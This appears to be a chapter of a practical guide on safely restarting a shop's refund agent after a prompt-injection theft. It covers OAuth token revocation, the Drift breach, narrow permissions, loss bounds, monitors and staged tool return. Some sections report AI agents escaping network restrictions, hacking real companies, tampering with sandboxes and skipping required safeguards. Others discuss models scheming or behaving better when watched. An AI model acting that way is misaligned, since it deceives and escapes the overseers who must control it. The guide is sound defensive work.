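
### Tokens that work after revocation

Agents often get access to other services through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application without giving it a password. An authorisation server issues the application an access token, which the application presents with each request. It often also issues a refresh token, which the application uses to obtain more access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published as the internet standards document RFC 7009, defines a procedure for cancelling both kinds of token.

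How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks access tokens. Some tokens are only reference numbers, which the service looks up on the authorisation server with every request, so the next request after a revocation fails. Others are self-contained. They list their own permissions and expiry time, usually with a digital signature that the service can verify, so the service doesn't contact the authorisation server. This is faster, but unless the two servers have some other way to communicate, a revoked token works until it expires.

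RFC 7009 requires authorisation servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends supporting it for access tokens. On a server that can revoke only refresh tokens, doing so stops the harness from getting new access tokens, but the current one works until it expires. If only the access token is revoked, the server may also revoke the matching refresh token but doesn't have to. If it doesn't, the harness can use the refresh token to get a new access token.

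Lodderstedt and colleagues describe three remedies. The service can check the token with the authorisation server at every use, which is probably worth the delay for payments. The authorisation server can notify the services directly when it revokes a token, though no standard covered how to do this in 2013. It can also issue access tokens that expire within minutes, so a revoked agent soon loses access. If the shop has none of these, it can switch off refunds at the payment provider, which blocks them even if the agent's token still works.

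A success message from the authorisation server doesn't confirm that the right token was revoked. Under RFC 7009, the server returns the same success code for a token that was already invalid, so someone who pastes the wrong string still gets a success message. RFC 7009 also warns that a revocation may reach some servers later than others. The shop should therefore try a harmless request with the old token, from a machine the agent can't reach, and try again several minutes later.

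Revoking tokens one at a time is slow if an agent has been using those of 40 employees. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would make an authorisation server cancel all of a user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more. This would help a security team act quickly, but the proposal is a draft, not a standard, and the February 2026 version expired on 29 August.

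### The Drift tokens, revoked and reissued

The Drift theft shows what can happen when a company reissues credentials before it has finished investigating. Drift held tokens that connected it to customers' accounts on services such as Salesforce, Slack and Google's email. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
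|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder gets into Salesloft's GitHub account, and afterwards into Drift's cloud systems, where the tokens are |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder uses the tokens to export customers' Salesforce data |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| 28 August | Google reports that the theft extends beyond Salesforce, and Salesforce disconnects every Salesloft product |
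| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's other products, but not Drift |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

The mass revocation in August dealt with the stolen Salesforce tokens, but when Salesloft announced it, the company also asked customers' administrators to log in and authorise the connection again. Reauthorising placed new tokens in Drift before anyone had found out how the intruder had taken the old ones from Drift's own systems. Eight days later, Google was advising customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline eight days after that.

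The early reconnection may have done no harm. None of the companies reports that anyone stole a reissued token, and Salesloft wrote at the time that it saw no ongoing malicious activity. However, in a later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, Salesloft wrote that the intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. Customers who reconnected in August therefore took a risk that neither they nor Salesloft could assess.

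Central revocation also covered only some credentials. Salesloft could replace the OAuth keys it managed, which invalidated the tokens that depended on them. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived secrets issued by those services. Salesloft could only ask these customers to revoke the keys themselves, one service at a time.

Salesloft was much more careful when it brought Drift back in September. Beforehand, it replaced tokens, employee passwords and application secrets, improved its logs, shortened internal sessions and cut privileges to the minimum each function needed. It also stopped using personal access tokens, a kind of long-lived key, for its GitHub account. Drift came back with only its core chat and reporting at first, and connections to other companies' services followed gradually.

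Salesforce could set its own conditions for reconnecting Salesloft's products because it controlled the receiving end of the connection and didn't need Salesloft's agreement. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) explains that it reconnected the products other than Drift after Mandiant had independently validated the repairs. Salesloft's status log, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), reports that each customer still had to reconcile its data with Salesloft's help before its records would synchronise again. Drift stayed disconnected "until further notice", and Salesforce closed the advisory in June 2026 without posting an update that it had reconnected Drift.

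The Drift case supports revoking credentials early and reissuing them late, but it can't show how well narrower permissions would restrain an agent that an attacker has misled. An outsider stole the tokens, and nobody has reported that the Drift agent itself did anything wrong.

### Permissions that follow from the task

It's better to base the new permissions on the handover brief, asking what each tool must do to answer the 23 letters. When people start from the old permissions, they tend to keep any they can't prove are unnecessary.

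| Tool | Old permission | What the task needs | Limit that another system enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read and send from the whole mailbox | Read the listed letters and reply to their senders | The mail server refuses other recipients |
| Orders | Read and change every record | Read one order at a time, by number | The database refuses changes and bulk exports |
| Refunds | Pay up to $200 to any account | Refund an order once, to the card that paid for it | The payment provider refuses any other destination and caps the total |
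| Notes | Read and write | Read notes and propose new ones | The store accepts a new note only from a person |

The shop can work all of these out together, though it may not issue them on the same day. The restriction on refunds would have made the most difference to the theft. If money can only go back to the card that paid for an order, a thief has to buy something first, and 14 false refunds can return no more than the thief spent, even if the agent is as gullible as before. The thief may keep the goods, so the shop can still lose money.

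Every agent should have its own identity. If the refund agent shares a login with the agent that handles payment disputes, the shop can't tell from the payment log which of them made a payment, and it can't revoke one agent's access without stopping both. Matsuoka also warns that agents can damage any backups their credentials let them access. The refund agent's new identity should not have access to the shop's backups or the other agent's notes.

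Giving each tool its own credential limits the damage from a leak, since someone who steals the token for reading orders can't use it to send money. A separate service can hold the long-lived secret behind the tokens and give the harness a short-lived token when a task starts, which keeps the secret out of the context window and the agent's files. Services can also refuse a token that arrives from an unexpected network address. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses and that they should treat any other successful connection as suspect. A partner that had already enforced the list would presumably have blocked many of the attacker's requests.

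Official guidance on how to set this up is still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity and authorisation practices could apply to agents inside companies. The project would produce a practical guide, built in the centre's laboratories with commercially available technology, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

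The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session by one of the paper's four authors. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments, and NCCoE says there that it will release further material on a rolling basis instead of holding a fixed comment period. A shop that has to restart an agent this month can't wait for the guide, but it can use the features its payment provider and mail service already have.

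### What a stolen key could cost

Let *m* be the largest refund the payment service allows, *r* the number of refunds it allows per hour, *T* the hours until a stolen credential expires, and *D* the hours until somebody notices and blocks it. The most a thief can take is

*m* × *r* × min(*T*, *D*).

If the service allows 20 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, a thief with the agent's credential can take up to $4,000 an hour. If nobody notices the theft, the losses can continue until the credential expires.

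| Credential | Refunds before it expires | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Key valid for 90 days | 43,200 | $8,640,000 |
| Token valid for 8 hours | 160 | $32,000 |
| Token valid for 15 minutes | 5 | $1,000 |

The $8.64 million is an upper bound, since a small shop would run out of money or notice long before the ninety days were up. If it noticed after twelve hours and blocked the key at once, it would lose $48,000. A 15-minute token limits the loss to $1,000 even if nobody notices.

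This limit on losses holds only if the service enforces the rate of 20 refunds an hour and the thief can't renew the token. If 20 an hour is only the agent's usual pace, a thief's script could send one refund a second, or 900 in 15 minutes, worth $180,000. Someone who has stolen the refresh token, or who still controls the agent's machine, can get a new access token every 15 minutes, so the token lifetime *T* no longer limits the loss.

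Short-lived tokens would not have stopped any of the payments in the original incident. At 20 an hour, 14 refunds take 42 minutes, so the harness would have fetched three tokens in turn and the agent would have made every payment with a valid one. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a copied token, but the shop needs limits on payment amounts and destinations to protect against an agent that misuses its own access.

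A cap on total spending works in both cases. Suppose the shop normally refunds about $1,000 a day and has the provider stop refunds at $1,500 a day. If a 90-day key were stolen and nobody noticed, the shop could lose up to $135,000 instead of $8.64 million. If it noticed the theft within a day, it would lose at most $1,500. However, a thief could use up the allowance every morning and leave honest customers waiting. The shop should get an alert when the agent reaches the cap, and a person should be able to pay refunds through a separate login.

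### Permission that was valid a minute ago

Suppose the harness confirms that the agent may pay five refunds, and the shop revokes that permission while the agent is still paying them. If the harness checks permissions only when it approves a plan, the remaining refunds still go out. Self-contained tokens have a similar problem, because a service that accepts one relies on an old decision without checking whether it still holds.

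*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The paper uses "recovery" to mean an agent's own attempt to finish a task after a tool fails, which is narrower than an operator's recovery from an incident. But a restarted agent with fewer permissions will often run into refusals and errors, so how it responds to them is part of the restart.

The ARGUS system keeps the security conditions for an action separate from the agent's plan. Before a file upload, for instance, somebody must have authorised the upload and a scanner must have checked that exact version of the file. If the scanner fails, the agent may use a different one, but it can't skip the scan. ARGUS can test the new plan on isolated copies, and it then checks the conditions again just before each real action.

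To test how ARGUS handles changing permissions, Ma and colleagues ran 448 scripted cases covering files, uploads, database queries and payments. Half used a version that treated permissions as fixed for the session, and half used a version that checked the current permissions at every sensitive action. In 112 cases for each version, something changed after planning. For example, the permission expired, somebody revoked it, or the service that confirms permissions became unreachable. The version that checked current permissions refused all 112 outdated actions, while the fixed version refused none.

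The fixed version could not detect the changes, so it was bound to score zero. A script chose the actions instead of a language model, so the experiment mainly tests whether the checks work, rather than how often an agent would attempt something they should block. It also shows that the live checks can allow legitimate recovery, which succeeded in all 16 cases where the permission remained valid and all 16 where the agent first had to obtain fresh evidence. Everything ran on local test systems, and the protection covers only tools that pass through the checker.

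In the payment cases, Ma and colleagues changed the fee from 20 to 21 after an approval. The new fee was still within the permitted limit, but ARGUS required a new approval because the old one covered a different payment. Similarly, approval to refund $45 on order 5142 shouldn't cover $54 on that order or $45 on another.

Live checks make the agent depend on the service that confirms permissions. When that service is down, ARGUS refuses the action. This is clearly right for refunds, because a customer can wait an hour. The choice would be harder for an agent that reorders medicine for a hospital. There, the operator might let a person authorise urgent orders during an outage.

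### When narrow permissions get in the way

The usual objection is that a tightly restricted agent can't do its job. Customers wait, staff do the work by hand, and eventually somebody restores the old permissions to stop the complaints. Ma and colleagues found some support for this in a separate experiment of 864 runs. They made a protective service fail and compared agents with no enforcement, agents that only received a refusal, and agents that also received guidance on a permitted alternative. GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with refusals alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The benefit depends on the model, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did almost perfectly with refusals alone. The estimate for GPT-4o mini is also uncertain, and its range includes no improvement.

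Some of the work that enforcement prevents is work that nobody should want. Without enforcement, Qwen Plus finished 30 of 36 tasks during the failures, but it met the security conditions in only 7 of them. A manager who counted finished tasks would have preferred the unprotected agent. Across the experiment, all 97 cases in which an agent acted without a required protection came from runs without enforcement. (Ma and colleagues note that a correctly built gate should produce zero such cases, so the zero confirms that theirs worked in the test and little more.)

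Their first experiment suggests that an operator can't rely on an agent to respect its limits just because it has been told about them. In 756 runs with seven models, agents skipped a required protection in about a third of the runs with no injected fault and in about half of those where the experimenters made the protective service fail. In a follow-up with four models, there were 68 runs in which agents kept planning an unprotected action after a signed check had reported that the protection was missing. The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protections in all 36 of its runs with targeted failures, while GPT-4.1 mini ignored them from the start in 25 of 36. Three of the seven were OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better, but an operator would have to test the particular model to find out.

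The Drift case gives a rough idea of how losing access affects a business. While Salesforce was disconnected, from 28 August to 7 September, Salesloft's customers could still make calls, send emails and import contacts from files, but activities didn't reach Salesforce and automatic imports stopped. Salesloft's own AI agents kept using increasingly outdated customer data from the last synchronisation. Customers then had to reconcile the two sets of records. The ten-day disruption was a nuisance but bearable, partly because customers had another way to do most of the work.

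The shop can plan such an alternative before it reduces the agent's permissions. Suppose it handles 30 refunds a day, and 27 of them are for $75 or less. It lowers the agent's limit to $75 and has a person pay the other three. At three minutes each, this takes nine minutes a day, or $4.50 at $30 an hour. A thief with a stolen 15-minute token could then take $375 instead of $1,000, and a person would have had to pay each of the fourteen $190 refunds. A thief who learned the new limit could request $75 at a time, so the shop still needs the limit on destinations.

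When the payment service refuses a refund because the amount is above the limit, its message should give that reason and name the form for proposing the refund to a person, so that the agent has a permitted way to continue. If the service returns only "error", the agent may retry, look for another tool or give up. The shop should also keep a record of refusals. If the agent is refused the same harmless order lookup forty times in a week, the permission is probably too narrow, and somebody can widen it for that lookup alone, with an expiry date.

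Reducing permissions can't make some jobs safe, because the useful action and the harmful one need the same permission. An agent that can delete old customer records on request, for example, can also delete the wrong ones. The operator can limit how many records it deletes per hour and keep copies that it can't reach, but if even one wrong deletion would be intolerable and irreversible, a person should do the deleting.

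## Closer monitoring after the restart

The payment provider can cap the refund agent's spending, and the mail server can restrict whom it writes to, but neither will alert the shop if the agent starts trying to pay the thief again. Somebody has to watch for that more closely than they would with a new agent. The shop may have misjudged the cause even though its replays showed no problem. A copy of the false note may remain in a data store that nobody checked and have no effect until the right request arrives. The thief can also try again with a single email, now knowing that the agent can pay refunds, that it pays amounts just under $200, and which wording works.

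Unlike the owner of a new agent, the shop has a record of how its agent behaves on ordinary days. It should use the part of the record from before 3 March, when the hostile email arrived, because the false note may have influenced the agent's behavior after that.

### Monitoring and approval

Monitoring means watching an agent while it works, with the power to interrupt it, whereas approval means that an action waits until a person allows it. Monitoring alone may not stop the agent from paying a fifteenth refund to the thief, though the shop may notice in time to prevent a sixteenth. If refunds require approval, the agent can't pay the fifteenth unless a person agrees.

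If the person who approves refunds is ill, customers wait and complain, but if the monitor breaks down, the agent carries on as usual and the shop may not notice for weeks. The monitor therefore needs an alarm that goes off if it stops working, for example when it fails to flag a daily test case.

The shop will probably want a person to approve refunds at first. But nobody can approve every order lookup and every note the agent reads, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them carefully. Monitoring can cover the lookups and notes instead. It can also cover the agent's attempts that another system refused, which may be the earliest evidence that the restart has failed.

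### One action or the whole trajectory

An action check examines a single tool call. It's fast, takes little compute, and can often run before the call goes through. A check on the refund tool would catch a refund of $900 or one to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. But under the shop's old rules, the check would have allowed all 14 false refunds.

A trajectory check examines the sequence of events, so it can connect the stranger's email with the agent's remark that the account is approved and then with repeated payments to that account. By the second or third payment, the pattern is fairly obvious. OpenAI added this kind of monitoring before it restored limited access to its long-running model. But some damage has usually happened before there is a sequence to examine, and a long trajectory is harder to judge than a short one. Like any model that reads the hostile email, the monitor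 should have no tools except one for raising an alert.

Neither check works well when the harm is spread over many sessions. If the thief sends one email a day for two weeks, each trajectory contains a single refund of $190. Likewise, the record of any one agent on OpenAI's message board covered only a small part of what the agents were doing together. The shop can detect much of this harm without a language model by adding up each account's refunds across all sessions and agents.

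Monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can also be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. For example, the refund agent might write "this account is pre-approved" before it pays anything, while its payments look normal until the second one. However, OpenAI warns that this evidence may be fragile, because larger models or changes in training methods or data could make the reasoning less informative. A shop that relies on this evidence should check after every model update that the monitor still catches the old incident from the reasoning.

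### What to watch in the refund agent

| What to watch | Where the evidence is | What raises an alert | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident's pattern | Payment ledger, the agent's reasoning | A second refund request for one account in a month, or any claim of standing approval | Switch off refunds |
| Old credentials | Each service's log of refused requests | Any use of a revoked key | Stop the agent and find the copy |
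| Removed memory | Log of the memory store, text of the context window | A request for a deleted entry, or wording that matches one | Stop the agent and find where the text survived |
| New recipients | Mail server, payment provider | An attempt to write to an address or pay a card that isn't on the task list | Read the session before the agent continues |
| Departures from normal behaviour | Counts for each hour and each letter | Far more refunds, order lookups or refusals than in February | Read the session the same day |

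The alerts on old keys and deleted notes should be very reliable, because a cleaned agent has no legitimate reason to use either. Spotting a revoked key also doesn't require interpreting any language. To detect the deleted notes, the shop keeps a list of their reference numbers and some distinctive phrases from them. The agent must not be able to read this list, because that would put the false note back into its context.

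Departures from normal behaviour are harder to define. Suppose the agent paid about 30 refunds a day in February. If refunds arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5, and an alert set three standard deviations above the mean would go off at 47. On an otherwise average day, the theft would have raised the count to 44, too few to trigger the alert. The count of refunds per account, though, would have gone from 1 to 14. The shop should first test each proposed alert on the records of the incident, and drop or change any that would have missed it.

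### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can be right about nearly every case it checks and still raise mostly false alarms. Let *b* be the share of cases that are bad, *s* the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If a monitor flags 90 per cent of bad cases and 1 per cent of good ones, the usefulness of its alarms depends mostly on how common bad cases are. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* gives two very different real rates. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models had internet access and found three incidents in which Claude hacked real companies. Anthropic also ran two other evaluations without safeguards, on tasks that couldn't be solved inside the sandbox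 (the closed test environment). Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape the sandbox or tamper with it in 1.5 per cent of those runs.

| Setting | Bad cases in 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, if the fix works and 1 refund in 1,000 is bad | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Refund agent, if the fix has failed and 1 in 50 is bad | 200 | 180 | 98 | 65% |
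| Claude with internet access, counting each incident as one run | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on the impossible tasks | 150 | 135 | 99 | 58% |

A developer who tested the monitor on the impossible tasks would conclude that most of its alarms were real, but on the ordinary evaluations only about one alarm in 520 would be. Because real cases of bad behaviour are so rare, operators often have to test monitors on collections of it. They should expect a much smaller share of alarms to be real once the monitor is in use.

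The shop should trust an alarm about the refund agent more just after the restart than a year later, because there is a real chance that the fix has failed. The shop can also use the number of alarms to judge whether the fix works. Over the first 300 refunds, it should expect about three alarms if the fix works and about eight if it has failed.

People can tolerate a monitor whose alarms are mostly false if it raises few of them. At 30 refunds a day, the shop would get about ten alarms a month, which would take less than an hour to review at five minutes each. With the same monitor, an agent that takes 30,000 actions a day would produce over 300 alarms a day, and nobody will keep up with the roughly 27 hours of daily reading for long.

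A slower second check reduces false alarms. Suppose it keeps 95 per cent of the real alarms and clears 95 per cent of the false ones. Of the 109 alarms in the table's top row, about 14 would remain, and eight or nine of those would be real. The second check would also discard a few real cases, so the two checks together would catch about 86 per cent of real cases instead of 90. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models reading the same misleading text.

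### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

OpenAI uses staged detectors on a large scale. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August after the attack on Hugging Face, describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each level. The investigators check the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

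OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can prove conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By contrast, on-call staff in June had advised letting the message-board run continue.

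The rules cover all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, they cover every use with tools. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some runs with tools unmonitored. By November, the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

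OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. The two 30-minute periods are also OpenAI's own figures, and they are targets, not measured results. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found gaps in the monitoring system in place up to 21 July and had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

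A shop that rents its model can't inspect the model's internal activity, but it can copy the general structure. Fixed rules check every action, a small model reads the sessions that the rules flag, and a person reads what remains. If the shop pays $200 a month for the agent's model, monitoring that adds 20 per cent would cost another $40 a month.

The shop shouldn't copy OpenAI's timings. At 20 refunds an hour, the original theft would have taken 42 minutes. An alert after 30 minutes and a pause 30 minutes later would have saved none of the $2,660. OpenAI's targets may suit research runs, where responders have to work out what a complicated program was doing. With payments, the provider's cap has to limit the loss immediately, and monitoring then helps the shop find out what went wrong.

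### The training run of 20 September 2026

About a month after OpenAI announced these rules, an agent tested them. An internal research model was in training on a search task, in which it had to identify a person from biographical details using only stored copies of web pages. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent got past the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first unauthorised internet access by an agent that OpenAI had reported since it announced the August safeguards. (Some copies of a Reuters report, including CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, wrongly date the incident to 2 September.)

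According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

According to its incident report, as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its safety case (its written argument that the run was safe) that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The second assumption proved correct, but detection did little good while the run continued.

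It isn't clear why a person who knew about the problem after 18 minutes didn't stop the run much sooner. Perhaps they believed the automatic shutdown had worked. If the alert was highest priority, the August rules called for a manual pause within half an hour, about two hours earlier than it happened.

If the refund agent had no spending cap and paid $190 twenty times an hour, it would make 56 payments in the time this run took to stop, for a loss of $10,640. A working automatic stop at the 15-minute mark would have limited the loss to five payments, or $950. Faster detection might therefore save the shop only a few minutes, even at great expense, while an untested stop could delay the shutdown by hours.

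### Testing the stop before the restart

The shop should test the stop before the rebuilt agent gets live credentials, and again whenever somebody changes the harness, the monitor or the payment connection. A useful test goes all the way from the suspicious event to the service that has to refuse the agent:

1. In an isolated copy, the tester gives the agent a request that should raise an alarm, such as a second refund on a test order. Somebody times the alert, the acknowledgement and the stop separately.
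2. The tester then tries a refund with the agent's own token. As with a revoked token, a success message isn't enough.
3. The tester looks for work that continues anyway, such as queued refunds, scheduled jobs and any program that automatically restarts the agent after a crash.
4. The tester repeats the exercise with something broken. The harness may have frozen, the monitor may have lost its connection, or the alert may have gone to a former employee.
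5. Somebody who didn't build the system stops the agent by hand, using only the written instructions. They should try this at a weekend, since 20 September was a Sunday.

Testing a stop under varied conditions is more informative than repeating the same test. After twenty successful stops in a row, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure is still about 14 per cent, even if the tests were random draws from real conditions. Tests usually aren't random draws, and a stop that works on a healthy system will tend to work every time on that system but may fail when the network is overloaded.

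The mechanism for stopping the agent should also depend as little as possible on the parts that may have failed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes the lesson that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be robust and independent of one another. If operators stop the refund agent by sending a command to the harness, a fault in the harness can both cause the incident and keep them from stopping the agent. Switching off refunds at the payment provider avoids this problem.

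Letting the agent's permission expire by default is even safer. The agent already receives payment tokens that expire after 15 minutes. If the service that issues them renews a token only after the monitor confirms that there are no problems, the agent loses access within 15 minutes of an alarm, even if nobody responds and no stop command arrives. It also loses access if the monitor fails, so monitoring outages interrupt refunds, which the shop can tolerate.

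OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

### How long to keep watching closely

The length of closer monitoring should depend on how much the agent has done, since two quiet weeks may cover 400 refunds or four. The bounds for clean replays apply here too. The shop takes ten days to reach 300 refunds, enough for a bound of about 1 per cent, and 100 days to reach the 3,000 needed for a bound of one in a thousand. If the monitor catches only 90 per cent of bad refunds, these bounds rise by about a ninth. They are still of little use in judging the risk from a thief who is waiting for the shop to relax its monitoring.

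The monitoring period also has to be long enough for the agent to reuse stored text. A false line in a monthly report can't affect the agent until somebody runs the report. The refund agent should therefore be monitored closely until it has processed at least 300 refunds, a full month has passed, and each scheduled job has run at least once. A model update or a wider permission should restart the count, because a somewhat different agent processed the earlier refunds.

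During that time, a person can read every session that leads to a refund. At two minutes each, reviewing 30 refunds a day takes an hour and costs about $900 over a month, roughly a third of the original loss. After that, the shop might read one session in five, chosen at random. If there are 14 separate false refunds, this sample has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.96), but if there is only one, the chance of including it is 20 per cent.

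Some checks should stay on permanently, such as alerts on revoked keys, deleted notes and repeated refunds to one account. They take almost no resources to run, and the thief may well return a year later.

### When an agent can tell that someone is watching

A capable model may behave well during close monitoring because its context contains signs that it is being watched. A month without incidents would then be weak evidence of how the agent will behave once people stop reading its sessions.

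Some evidence supports this concern. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to the task, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising evaluations, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

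More reassuringly, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their written reasoning in ways that would make monitoring less reliable, even when told about the monitoring. Larger models were better at it, but all the models got worse when they had to reason for longer. A model that can't disguise its reasoning might still act differently when it detects an observer, but a monitor that reads the reasoning would have some chance of noticing why.

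An agent misled by a stranger's email has no obvious reason to hide its payments, since it believes they are approved. Concealment is a much more serious concern if the agent exceeded its instructions without an outsider's influence, because that tendency may persist and depend on circumstances.

While the shop is monitoring the agent closely, it only needs the agent to behave well when observed. The risk comes when the shop reduces the monitoring, so the agent should have no way of telling when that happens. The shop leaves any mention of monitoring out of the system prompt, the handover brief and the notes, and it chooses which sessions to read only after they have finished. It can also add altered copies of real letters to the queue before and after the reduction and compare how the agent handles them. Throughout, the shop keeps checking the per-account totals in the payment ledger, which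 don't depend on what the agent writes about its reasons.

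## Returning tools in stages

Returning the rebuilt refund agent's tools in stages takes weeks longer than giving it all its new keys on its first day back, but the shop has two reasons to accept the delay.

Returning tools in stages limits the damage if the fix is wrong. An agent that can only write drafts may still obey a hostile email, but the result is a bad draft that a person can delete. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after the repairs of early July 2026, it launched tens of thousands of agent runs, relying on a fix that had missed the cause. A few dozen runs would have put far less at risk, although they might not have revealed a rare behaviour.

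Returning tools in stages also makes it easier to find which one brought a problem back. Suppose the shop returns every tool on Monday, and on Thursday a customer receives somebody else's address. The order lookup, the notes or the mail tool could be involved. If instead the mail tool came back on Wednesday, after the other tools had run for a week without trouble, the shop would know to check the mail tool first. This wouldn't prove that the mail tool was the cause, since it may only have exposed an older problem.

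### Which tools come back first

The shop can rank its tools by whether it can undo their actions, how much a single action can affect, and whether they can send data or money outside the shop.

| Tool | Can the shop undo it? | How far one action reaches | What can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Nothing to undo | The agent's own context | Nothing, until another tool sends it |
| Write a draft | Yes, by deleting it | The person who reads it | Nothing |
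| Send a reply | No | One customer | Data |
| Write a note | Only if somebody traces what came from it | Every later session, and the disputes agent | Nothing directly |
| Pay a refund | Rarely | One account | Money |

A tool's greatest risk should determine when it returns, because averaging its risks would make note-writing look fairly safe. Writing a note costs no money and anyone can delete it, but the false note of 3 March reached a weekly summary and a second agent before the shop noticed. The refund agent therefore only proposes notes, and a person decides whether to accept them.

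Some tools are too broad to rank. "Run code" could mean adding up a column of figures or deleting a database, depending on what the machine can access. The operator has to rank a particular version of the tool, and can often return a weaker version much sooner. For example, an agent that needs to search the web may manage with stored copies of web pages, which it can read without sending anything to the sites. Similarly, the refund agent could propose refunds on a form for a person to pay.

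### Why combinations matter

Ranking tools one at a time misses harm that takes several of them. An attacker can steal data through an agent that reads private data, takes in text from strangers and has a way to send something out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Each ability is tolerable by itself, and so, usually, is a pair:

- An agent that reads customers' records and strangers' letters but can't send anything may write a harmful draft, which goes nowhere.
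- An agent that reads records and sends letters but never sees outside text can make mistakes, but no stranger can steer it.
- An agent that answers strangers' letters without access to any records has nothing private to reveal.

When all three are present, a thief can ask the agent to confirm the delivery address for somebody else's order. Stealing money takes only a stranger's text and a payment tool, and the original theft didn't involve any private data.

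Letting the refund agent send replies is therefore a bigger step than it looks, because the agent already reads orders and emails from strangers. The shop can reduce the danger by limiting one of these three abilities. The harness passes the sender's address to the order database, which returns only that customer's orders, and the mail server sends the reply only to the address on file. The model does not choose either address. A misled agent can then reveal little to customers beyond what they already know about their own orders.

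Dangerous combinations can also form across several agents. Matsuoka describes an invented company in which some agents can only draft text while others hold credentials. The drafting agents do no damage themselves but can carry a planted instruction to the others. He also gives an example with two classes of agents, neither of which could sustain the spread of an infection by itself. When infections also pass between the classes, each generation of infections is on average 1.092 times the size of the last, so the spread grows. Isolation and controls on stored text reduce the figure to 0.381, and the spread dies out. The numbers are constructed, but they show why the shop should list the abilities of all agents that share a notes store together, including the disputes agent.

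An operator can't test every combination of tools. Four tools make 16 possible sets, counting the empty one, and a plan that returns them in a fixed order tests at most five. The agent may later run with one of the other eleven. If the order database fails while refunds still work, the agent could pay a refund based only on a letter. The shop should make refunds depend on the order lookup, so that the refund tool is off whenever the database is down.

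### A stage plan for the refund agent

Suppose the shop receives 60 letters a day and pays 30 refunds, of which 10 are for $20 or less. A full plan might look like this:

| Stage | Tools | Limits | Test for promotion | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated replay | Stand-ins for all tools | No live credentials and no outside connection | 300 replays without a violation, including the hostile email and variants of it | Any request for a forbidden refund: return to the search for the cause |
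| 2. Order lookup and drafts | Live order lookup, drafts | Only the sender's own orders; a person sends every letter and pays every refund | 300 reviewed drafts without a violation | Another customer's data in a draft, or a claim of standing approval: stage 1 |
| 3. Replies | The same, and sending mail | Only to the address on file; 100 replies a day | 300 reviewed replies without a violation | An attempt to write to anyone else: stage 2. Another customer's data in a reply: stage 1 |
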